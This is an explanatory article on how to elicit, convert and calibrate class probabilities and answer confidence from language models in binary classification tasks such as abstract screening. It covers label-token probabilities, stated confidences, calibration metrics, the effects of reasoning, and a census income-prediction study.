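# Class probabilities and answer confidence in language models: eliciting, converting and calibrating them for binary classification

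## Class probability and confidence in the chosen answer

Binary classification means putting each case into one of two classes: an email is spam or it isn't, a tumour is malignant or benign. A language model can do this without special training if someone writes the question into its input and reads "yes" or "no" from its reply. Most users also want a number with the answer, so that they can rank the cases or pick out the doubtful ones for a person to check. One call per case is enough to get this number, but it can be either the probability that the case belongs to the class of interest or the probability that the model's answer is correct. If "yes" means that the case belongs to that class, the two probabilities are the same when the model answers "yes", but when it answers "no", a high value of one goes with a low value of the other.

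A systematic review tries to find every study on its question. Medical researchers writing one search databases, read the title and abstract of every result, and discard most of them. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as binary classification. Across its six reviews, the share of articles that passed screening ranged from 2.5% to 26%, with a median of 10.8%. This share is the base rate, the proportion of a population that belongs to the class of interest.

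*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) used two Llama models to screen 1,888 records. The prompt asked for a final decision of "RELEVANT" or "NOT RELEVANT", followed by a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Records that scored below 80% went to a human reviewer. The score refers to whichever decision the model made, so a firmly rejected abstract and a firmly accepted one can both score 95%.

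### Three quantities

Let "relevant" be the positive class, the label coded as 1 or "yes", whose probability the task asks for. (Which label gets this role is up to whoever sets the task.) Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, separate three quantities:

- The class probability, s, is the model's probability that the label is the positive class, whatever answer it gave.
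- The answer confidence, c, is the model's reported probability that the answer it chose is correct.
- The prediction confidence, q, is the larger of s and 1 − s.

With only two labels, s equals c after a "yes" and 1 − c after a "no", provided that c refers to the chosen label. A "no" with c = 0.95 therefore gives s = 0.05, so the abstract is very probably irrelevant. A "yes" with c = 0.55 gives s = 0.55. The abstract labelled "no" has a much higher answer confidence but a much lower class probability.

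Six invented abstracts show what this does to a list.

| Abstract | Model's answer | c | s | q | Actually relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |
| B | yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | yes |
| C | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes |
| D | no | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
| E | no | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |
| F | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | no |

Suppose a reviewer wants to start with the abstracts most likely to be relevant, but mistakes c for s and sorts by the confidence column. The order is then E, A, D, F, C, B, with the model's most confident "no" first and the relevant abstract B last. Sorting by s gives A, F, B, C, D, E, which puts the three relevant abstracts in places 1, 3 and 4 instead of 2, 5 and 6. In a real review the ordering by c would probably be worse, since at a base rate near 10% most of the correct answers are "no", and the most confident of these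 would fill the top of the list.

Even so, c is useful for selective prediction, which means deciding automatically where the model is confident enough and passing the other cases to a person. Wang and colleagues used it this way with an 80% cut-off. Applied to the table, that cut-off would send B, C and F to a reviewer, including the two cases the model got wrong, C and F. Using q would select the same three, because q equals c whenever c is at least 0.5. In the examples that Sun and colleagues collected, c was at least 0.5 over 97% of the time.

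Sun and colleagues also argue that the common conclusion that language models' confidence is unreliable comes partly from mixing up c and s. This is plausible for studies that needed a class probability but scored the raw confidence. It can't explain all of the unreliability, because if a third of a model's answers at c = 0.95 are wrong, the model is overconfident, and converting those confidences to class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 does not correct that.

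### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. If the prompt makes the reply begin with "yes" or "no", anyone with access to the first token's probabilities can compare those of the two answers. Suppose "yes" has 0.60, "no" has 0.20, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. Dividing the probability of "yes" by their sum, 0.80, gives "yes" a class probability of 0.75. A class probability computed this way, from the tokens that name the labels, is called a label-token probability.

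A model writes a stated probability, such as "95%", as text in its reply, and nothing in the procedure forces that number to agree with the probability of the "yes" that came before it. Stated values also tend to cluster around a few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on SST-2, a standard dataset of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different values over the whole dataset, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences.

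Both s and c can be read from token probabilities or stated by the model when prompted. The probability of the "yes" token gives s, and the probability of the token for the label the model chose gives c. A prompt can ask for s, how likely the abstract is to be relevant, or for c, how likely the decision is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated ones are not, or the reverse, and they want evaluators to say which signal they test. For a classifier, evaluators would also have to say whether the probability is that the abstract is relevant or that the decision is right.

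### Measuring the numbers

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the usual illustration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. This is answer calibration, which the literature calls confidence calibration. Medical statisticians ask for class calibration. In the example Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give in *Calibration*, 10 in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have or develop the disease. A model can have one kind of calibration without the other. For the screening task, answer calibration requires that 95 of 100 decisions with c = 0.95 be right, and class calibration requires that 5 of 100 abstracts with s = 0.05 be relevant.

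Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the mismatch into one figure. One sorts the cases into bins by reported probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average reported probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |f_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, f_b is the observed frequency and p_b is the average reported probability. The observed frequency is the share of correct answers for answer calibration and the share of positive cases for class calibration. Suppose 30 of 300 abstracts with s = 0.05 are relevant, as are 60 of 100 with s = 0.80. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0875. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the ECE depends on the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify.

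The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between a probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. Lower is better. Abstract E is irrelevant and has s = 0.05, so its squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025. If it had been relevant, the squared difference would have been 0.95² = 0.9025. Over the six abstracts, the Brier score for s is 0.18. Using c instead of s by mistake gives 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every abstract. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting something other than the true frequency cannot improve the score on average.

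AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The table has three relevant and three irrelevant abstracts, which make nine relevant–irrelevant pairs. The relevant abstract has the higher s in seven of these pairs, for an AUROC of 0.78, and the higher c in two, for an AUROC of 0.22.

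Papers on model confidence often report a different kind of AUROC, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define as the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. On the six abstracts, c scores 0.75 by that definition (six of eight pairs). So c is decent at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones but worse than chance at separating relevant abstracts from irrelevant ones.

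### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

In a review where 10.8% of the articles are relevant, a classifier could ignore the abstracts and report the base rate, s = 0.108, for every article. Its ECE would be zero, because all the articles fall in one bin and exactly 10.8% of them are relevant. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every relevant article ties with every irrelevant one, and a reviewer who sorted by its output would be reading in random order. Its Brier score would be 0.108 × 0.892, or about 0.096, which is well below 0.25 only because relevant articles are rare.

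Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the same argument about answer confidence. A constant confidence score equal to the model's overall accuracy has zero calibration error but carries no information about any particular question. They add that calibration depends on the population as well as the score. The constant 0.108 illustrates this too, since it would be more than four times the inclusion rate in the review where Aigner and colleagues counted 2.5% of articles as included.

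Good ranking can also come with bad calibration. If every s in the table were halved, the order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.78, but no abstract would reach 0.5, and a rule that accepts at 0.5 would discard all six. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of two models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. In a study of two million British patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, so NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better. But it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. If treatment began at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

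### Why research came to measure answer confidence

The word "confidence" had both meanings before research on the subject turned mostly to language models. Guo and colleagues worked largely with classifiers that choose among many classes, and defined confidence as the probability that the predicted class is correct. That probability is a sensible summary when there are a hundred classes. For binary models, they used the predicted probability that the label is 1, and called it the confidence for the positive class.

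For open-ended questions, c was then the only practical choice. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities over the lettered options of a multiple-choice question. An open-ended question has no such list, and a model spreads its probability over all the possible wordings of an answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They got around this by turning the problem into binary classification. They had the model propose an answer, showed it that answer in a new prompt, and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability on "True" P(True). It is an answer confidence with respect to the original question and a class probability with respect to the new one, where the positive class is "the proposed answer is correct".

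In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) dropped the second prompt in their simplest method. Many chatbots did not expose their token probabilities, so the prompt asked for a best guess and, in the same reply, the probability between 0 and 1 that the guess was correct. For gpt-3.5-turbo on trivia questions, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for probabilities estimated by sampling ten answers and counting. Both methods were poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions (0.389 and 0.451). Those models are long out of date, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The format has lasted better. The screening prompt of Wang and colleagues also asks for a decision followed by a confidence in it.

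The standard way of scoring confidence uses a calibration metric, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe as needing two inputs per example, a confidence score and a judgement of whether the output is correct. Neither input specifies a class. These inputs are enough for a trivia question. If the model answers "Washington" with c = 0.7, the other 0.3 is spread over every other name it might have given. When the task is to classify an abstract as relevant or irrelevant, the remainder belongs to the other label, so the task can ask for the probability of either label.

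## Reading a probability from the answer token

A label-token probability starts from a prompt that allows only two replies, such as "Is this abstract relevant? Answer yes or no only." The model's token probabilities come from scores, called logits. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for "yes" and "no", so it cancels when one compares the two labels only with each other:

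s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

Here z_yes and z_no are the scores of the two label tokens. The right-hand form is the logistic function of their difference, so s depends only on that difference. Suppose z_yes = 14.2 and z_no = 15.3. The difference is −1.1, exp(1.1) is about 3, and s = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The model would write "no", and its answer confidence would be 0.75. The formula forces the two probabilities to sum to one, so their sum doesn't show that the model would give matching probabilities if asked about the negated statement.

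Reading a probability from the answer token works only if the label is the next token. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ensured this by starting the model's reply with the opening of a structured record, up to the quotation mark before the label. They read the scores at that point, where the two labels together usually had nearly all the probability.

### Other tokens and other spellings

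Without such a device, much of the probability can go to tokens other than "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.03 and "no" has 0.01, the formula gives s = 0.75, the same as for 0.60 and 0.20. But in the first case, 96% of the probability is on other tokens, perhaps "The" or "Based", so the 0.75 describes only the remaining 4%.

Some researchers use the raw probability of the chosen label instead of normalising it. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed the ECE both ways for five small open models on five datasets with five prompts each. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average over the 125 combinations, and by more than 0.05 in over half of them. The largest gap was for Mistral-7B on the SST-2 film reviews, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. Nearly all of the apparent miscalibration in that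 case came from probability on tokens that weren't labels. Papers call both versions ECE, so two published figures for label tokens may not be comparable.

A simple safeguard is to add up the probability on the valid answers before normalising. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does this with the five most likely tokens the interface returns, and excludes from its main analyses any case where the valid tokens' probabilities sum to less than 0.90.

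Some of the missing probability may be on other spellings of the same label. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space are usually different tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examines this on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in an image. A readout that counted one spelling of each label gave "yes" on 76% of the questions in one part of the benchmark. Many of these were readout errors. When the model actually wrote "No", the readout still gave "yes" on 81% of the questions whose correct answer was yes, and on 31% to 50% of those whose correct answer was no.

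The remedy is to consider all the spellings of each label. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a system for detecting false statements about images, sums the probabilities of five forms of "True" and does the same for "False". *RAMP* (2026) describes a readout that takes the highest-scoring spelling of each label. The two methods can disagree. If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "yes" has 0.15 and "No" has 0.40, summing gives s = 0.45/0.85 = 0.53, which favors "Yes", but a model that always picks the likeliest token (greedy decoding) will write "No". *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* proves that the maximum over complete sets of spellings matches the greedily written answer whenever the top token is in one of the sets, apart from exact ties, which occurred on 8 of 3,000 questions. The maximum is therefore the right check against the written answer, but the sum is better for estimating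 a probability because the spellings are separate ways of giving the same reply.

A model can split its probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", an example from *Express Your Doubts* (2025). In principle one could sum over every string with the same meaning, but no general procedure lists them all. Labels that span several tokens cause a smaller problem. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a Llama model's tokenizer splits "SUPPORTS" into three tokens and "REFUTES" into two. The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Occasionally the most likely first token belonged to one label, but the other label was more likely overall. Single-token labels such as "A" and "B" avoid this problem.

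The first token may also not be an answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, then scored the first character of each reply, as their standard pipeline did. Apparent accuracy fell by 72% to 88% because replies opened with words like "Let" or "Looking". When they instead appended "Final answer:" to the same reasoning and allowed only an option letter next, accuracy returned to its usual level, which showed that the scoring method had caused the drop.

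### Labels, positions and wording

Labelling the options "A" and "B" introduces a bias, since a model may favour the token "A" whatever it stands for. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* by swapping the letters for "True" and "False". The probability of the same answer changed by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral-7B, 19.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0 for Gemma-2-9B. A shift of 20 points could move an abstract's probability across 0.5 just because the options were listed differently.

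Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random for each question. This stops the bias from favouring one class across a whole dataset, but each individual probability still contains it. Asking in both orders and averaging the score differences removes more of the bias, but requires a second call. Let d be the score difference between "yes" and "no" without the bias, and suppose the model adds a constant b to the score of whichever answer is labelled "A". The measured difference is d + b when "yes" is "A" and d − b when "yes" is "B", so the average is d. If the two orders give s = 0.70 and s = 0.46, the differences are 0.85 and −0.16, the average is 0.34, and s becomes 0.58. Real biases needn't be constant, so the cancellation is usually incomplete.

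The prompt's wording matters at least as much. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested how seven models that accept images judged whether inputs were unsafe, using two benchmarks and 15 prompts that all asked for "U" or "S" as the first token. The prompts differed only in phrasing and in what the model could write after the label. For a given input, the average standard deviation of the "unsafe" probability across prompts was between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Most of this variation (87%) was between paraphrases that allowed the same output format. Inputs whose scores varied more were misclassified more often.

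The scores were overconfident too. Weng and colleagues ranked the prompts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is high for confident mistakes. For the middle-ranked prompt, average prediction confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. For every model on both benchmarks, that prompt had a worse log loss than answering 0.5 every time.

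Averaging over prompts makes a label-token probability much less arbitrary, but not reliable. The average of the 15 probabilities had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 model–benchmark pairs, even when the researchers picked that prompt using the test labels. Averaging three prompts gave 60% of the full improvement over a middling prompt, and averaging seven gave 83%. But on one of the two benchmarks, the averaged scores had a mean log loss of 0.743, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5.

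A remedy that takes less computation is to correct for label priors, meaning a model's tendency to favour one label across all inputs. One such method, batch calibration, divides each label's probability by its average over a batch of unlabelled cases and then normalises again. Weng and colleagues tried it on one reference prompt. It lowered the log loss in 9 of 14 pairs and the ECE in only 5, while the 15-prompt average had a lower log loss in all 14. Batch calibration also has a problem in screening, where it corrects for the rarity of relevant abstracts as if it were bias. If 10.8% of abstracts are relevant and a model's average s is, correctly, 0.108, the correction turns an abstract with s = 0.108 into one with s = 0.5.

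### How the protocol changes comparisons with stated confidence

Studies that compare token probabilities with stated ones have reached opposite conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that how the token probability is measured can determine the conclusion. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions (20 combinations), using Tian and colleagues' prompt to get an answer and a stated probability together. They then kept each answer, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed, and varied how they measured the answer's token probability. Since most answers had several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which doesn't shrink just because an answer is long.

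The context in which the token score was read mattered most. In one condition, only the question and the word "Answer:" preceded the answer. In another, the answer followed the full prompt that had originally produced it. Going from the bare question to the full prompt raised the mean token score for the same answers from 0.149 to 0.732, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so on average they did better than the token scores with the bare question and worse than those with the full prompt.

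The ECE changed just as much, but not in a common direction. The difference in ECE between the two methods averaged 0.304 in the bare context and shifted by an average of 0.287 between contexts. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better-calibrated method changed, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie in both contexts. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Kim and Kang then changed the prompt one piece at a time to find the cause. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little effect. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess accounted for most of the difference. With that instruction, the stated probabilities went from leading the token scores by 0.153 AUROC to trailing them by 0.019. Asking for a probability had almost no effect on how well the token scores ranked answers. A plausible explanation is that a bare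 question leaves the model free to open with a full sentence, so a short answer gets little probability even when the sentence would give the same answer.

The results also depend on which string is scored. Some evaluations score the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. With the full prompt, this lowered the mean token score from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.783. The higher AUROC is of no use in practice, because computing the score requires the correct answer. Reading only the first token of the answer, instead of averaging over all its tokens, had a smaller effect, changing the ECE difference by 0.05 to 0.06.

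Yes/no classification should be less exposed to these effects, since its answers are short and fixed in advance. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for a letter, the context shifted the ECE difference by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and the method with the better AUROC never changed. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the shift was 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. Asking for a single label therefore removes most of the problem for most models. Reading the probability in the prompt that will be used in practice is still safer, because in the free-text experiments a threshold or correction fitted in one context did not carry over to another.

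### After the model has reasoned

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If x is the case and r is the reasoning, the label token then gives the probability of "yes" given both x and r. By that point r has usually reached a conclusion, and the token mostly repeats it. The quantity a classifier needs is the average over the different chains the model might have written:

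s ≈ (1/K) · Σ P(yes | x, r_k)

where r_1 to r_K are separately sampled chains. (*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) builds on an average of this kind.) Suppose that seven of ten chains conclude that an abstract is relevant, with a label-token probability of 0.99, and three conclude the opposite, with 0.01. The average is 0.70. Anyone who reads a single chain sees either 0.99 or 0.01 and has no sign that the case was doubtful.

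Chegini and colleagues tested how reasoning before the answer affects binary classifiers that flag unsafe text or unsupported answers. They read the same label tokens with and without reasoning, and measured recall, the share of positive cases caught, with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of negative cases. For a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, reasoning improved accuracy but lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. Scores after reasoning clustered near 0 and 1, and false alarms scored as high as correct detections, so no threshold could separate them. They also cut the reasoning off after each token and read the label probabilities at that point. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning.

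Reasoning doesn't always cause this loss. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, reasoning produced few false alarms, and QwQ-32B's recall at the same 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%, and across the datasets for detecting unsupported answers, the average generally matched or beat the better mode. Averaging requires one extra pass without reasoning, which takes little compute compared with the reasoning itself.

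Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the explanation directly on models that answer questions about images. They scored each confidence measure by how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On the mathematical questions of MathVista, prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the ranking score of its answer probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. They then took 3,900 answers to another set of questions and blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning. This raised the ranking score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So most of the drop on those questions occurred because the reasoning already contained the answer.

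Agreement between ten sampled answers did better. With reasoning, its ranking score rose from 0.345 to 0.684 on MathVista. But it fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on pet breed identification, the only pure classification task of the four, where reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy. Sampling several chains seems worth the extra computation where reasoning helps with the task, but the evidence is weaker for plain classification.

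Other papers also find that the answer token's probability is less informative after reasoning. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tests whether the answer token's uncertainty can separate false "yes" replies from true ones on yes/no questions about images. After reasoning, the AUROC was 0.432, worse than chance. The uncertainty of the tokens in the reasoning text reached 0.786, so the information was still present earlier in the reply. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) reports that thresholds on the "yes" and "no" probabilities stop being useful once the model has reasoned. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) studies models that grade other models' outputs and finds that leaving out the reasoning spreads the scores out again and often improves the grades.

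### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some commercial interfaces return only text, without token probabilities. One can then estimate the probability of "yes" by sending the same prompt many times with random sampling and computing the fraction of "yes" replies, but ten calls can only give multiples of 0.1. Asking the model to state a probability takes one call, but the stated number is a different signal from the probability of the answer token.

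Plaud and colleagues use logit bias, a setting that some interfaces offer even when they hide the probabilities. It adds a constant to the score of a chosen token. To test whether s is at least t, one adds b = −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the score of "yes". Under greedy decoding, the model then writes "yes" exactly when z_yes + b ≥ z_no, which is equivalent to s ≥ t. The abstract from the start of this section has a score difference of −1.1. For t = 0.2, the bias is 1.39, so the difference becomes positive and the model writes "yes". For t = 0.3, the bias is 0.85, so the difference stays negative and the model writes "no". From these two calls, we know that s is between 0.2 and 0.3.

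Adding the same large bonus to both labels keeps the model from outputting any other token. With a bonus of 50, all 4,000 test replies were one of the two labels, and every one agreed with the model's true probability. Because the bonus forces the model to output a label immediately, the method only measures how it answers without reasoning first.

Repeating such queries for every case would recover each s to any precision. Plaud and colleagues study what one query per case can do. To estimate the Brier score, for example, they draw t at random between 0 and 1 for each labelled case and test whether s is at least t. A positive case gets a penalty of 2(1 − t) if s is below t, and a negative case gets a penalty of 2t if s is at least t; otherwise the penalty is zero. Averaged over all values of t, the penalty equals the squared error exactly. For a relevant abstract with s = 0.25, that is 0.75²,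 or 0.5625. A single penalty is noisy, but the noise averages out over a dataset, so one can estimate the Brier score without learning any individual probability.

The same idea works for temperature scaling, a correction that multiplies every score difference by one fitted number. Plaud and colleagues tested it on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where they could compare the result with the true probabilities. They used the 3,270 yes/no questions in the validation set of BoolQ, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They also made 56,168 true/false statements from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by pairing each question with each of its four options. They fitted the correction on 1,024 examples, measured it on others, and repeated this over 100 random splits. One query per calibration example recovered over 98% of the improvement that ordinary temperature scaling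 achieves with full access to the probabilities. Reconstructing the probabilities from repeated queries needed five or six queries per example to match that result.

Plaud and colleagues simulated all replies except those to the 4,000 test queries from the models' known scores, which is reasonable because agreement in that test was perfect. A larger restriction is that the method only works with interfaces that offer logit bias.

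Where it does, the fitted correction also works on new cases with one call each, if the task needs only a decision. If the correction halves every score difference, a corrected probability of 0.3 corresponds to an uncorrected s of about 0.155. A reviewer who wants every abstract above 0.3 can therefore run the test once per abstract at t = 0.155. Ranking those abstracts by relevance would take more calls, because each reply shows only which side of the threshold an abstract is on.

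## Asking the model to state a number

When a prompt asks for a probability, its wording determines which one comes back. Three requests are common, shown here for the screening task:

| Request | Example prompt | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | "What is the probability that this abstract is relevant? Reply with a number from 0 to 1." | s |
| Answer, then confidence | "Is this abstract relevant? Answer yes or no, then give the probability that your answer is correct." | a label and c |
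| Probability for each label | "Give the probability that this abstract is relevant and the probability that it is not." | s, and a second number that should equal 1 − s |

For an abstract with a 20% chance of being relevant, the ideal replies are "0.2", "no, 0.8" and "0.2, 0.8". The first reply contains no decision, so the user has to choose a threshold. The two numbers in the third may not sum to one. If a model writes 0.3 and 0.9, the user can divide 0.3 by their sum to get s = 0.25, but it's unclear whether either original number should be trusted. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) notes that when models list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, the confidences often sum to more than one. A sum of exactly one is weak evidence of consistency, because the model can get the second number by subtracting the first from one.

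With the second request, it also matters whether the model states its confidence before or after answering. *CALIBER* (2026) defines these as different quantities. Before the answer, the number estimates P(correct | x), the chance that the model will get case x right. Afterwards, it estimates P(correct | x, z, ŷ), where z is the model's reasoning and ŷ is the answer it gave. Suppose an abstract has an 80% chance of being relevant, and a model with random sampling answers "yes" 70% of the time. The right confidence before answering is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. After a "yes" it is 0.8, and after a "no" it is 0.2. Only the later number can be turned into a class probability, because 0.62 isn't the probability of either label.

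Confidence stated after the answer also tends to be somewhat better than confidence stated before it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two across open and closed models, with 1,800 samples per subject area. In nearly all settings, the later number was better calibrated and predicted correctness better. The gains were mostly modest. They were largest on mathematical tasks, presumably because working through a problem reveals how hard it is.

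### Predicting income from census records

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) compared the first request with a label-token probability on the same cases. They turned each of 160,000 records from a 2018 US Census Bureau survey into a list of ten facts about a person, such as age and sex. The positive class was an income above $50,000.

In the token version, Cruz and colleagues offered the two income ranges as options A and B and averaged the scores over both orders of the options. In the other version, they asked "What is the probability that this person's yearly income is above $50,000?" They started the reply with "0." and let the model fill in the digits, taking the most likely numeric token at each of two steps. Both versions are meant to estimate s, so the experiment compares two ways of getting a class probability, not class probability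 with answer confidence.

They tested 17 models with 2 to 141 billion parameters. Sixteen formed eight pairs, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version of it that had then gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The seventeenth was GPT-4o mini, also instruction-tuned. All of these models are now old. The following rows show the range of results:

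| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B, instruction-tuned | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

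Stating the probability lowered the ECE for eight of the nine instruction-tuned models, though only by a tiny amount for Llama 3 70B. Among the base models, five improved and three got worse. The stated probabilities usually ranked people slightly less well. On the study's other four prediction tasks from the same survey, most instruction-tuned models again had a lower ECE with stated probabilities, and AUROC fell on three of the four.

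A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model can tell the two classes apart. The smallest Gemma model's token probabilities put nearly everyone's income above $50,000 with near certainty. Only about 37% of the people earned that much, so the ECE was 0.63. The model's stated probabilities cut the ECE by more than half, but their AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

GPT-4o mini did much better. Cruz and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 1.5 million labelled records, and it had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.79. GPT-4o mini's stated probabilities were almost as well calibrated and ranked people better, without any labelled examples. XGBoost, a stronger conventional method trained on the same records, beat both with an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE that rounds to zero. On each of the five tasks, at least one language model was well calibrated, but which one varied by task, so finding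 out which model to trust requires some labelled cases.

A good overall ECE can also hide errors that differ between groups. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B were the two worst cases. They gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than those of Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. Most other models had smaller differences.

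### Why uncertain outcomes are a harder test

Two people with the same ten facts in their records can have very different incomes, so even a perfect predictor would often have to give a probability well away from 0 and 1. Most quiz questions, by contrast, determine a single correct answer, so a model that knows the subject can be both accurate and nearly certain.

Suppose 100 people have identical records and 60 of them earn more than $50,000. The right class probability for each of them is 0.60. A model that answers "above" every time has an accuracy of 60% whether it gives s = 0.60 or s = 0.98, but its Brier score is 0.24 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. If the same model habitually gives 0.99 on a quiz where it gets 97 of 100 questions right, its calibration gap is only 0.02, so the same habit of giving numbers near 1 looks like good calibration on the quiz.

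Screening abstracts falls somewhere in between. Many abstracts make it clear whether the full paper will meet the review's criteria, but others don't, and for those a probability near 0.5 may be the best possible answer.

Cruz and colleagues found that token probabilities from base models clustered around 0.5, while those from the instruction-tuned versions were often near 0 or 1. On this task, tuning Llama 3 70B did not change how well it ranked cases (the AUROC was 0.86 before and after), but it made the model much too confident. Average prediction confidence was 0.07 below accuracy for the base model and 0.22 above it for the tuned model.

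They then varied how much information Mixtral 8x7B received about each person, starting with only place of birth and race and adding two facts at a time. With so little information, a calibrated model must give cautious probabilities. Both the base and tuned versions were less confident when they had fewer facts, but the tuned model still separated people sharply even where the data couldn't support it. Across the different amounts of information, the standard deviation of its scores was between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base model.

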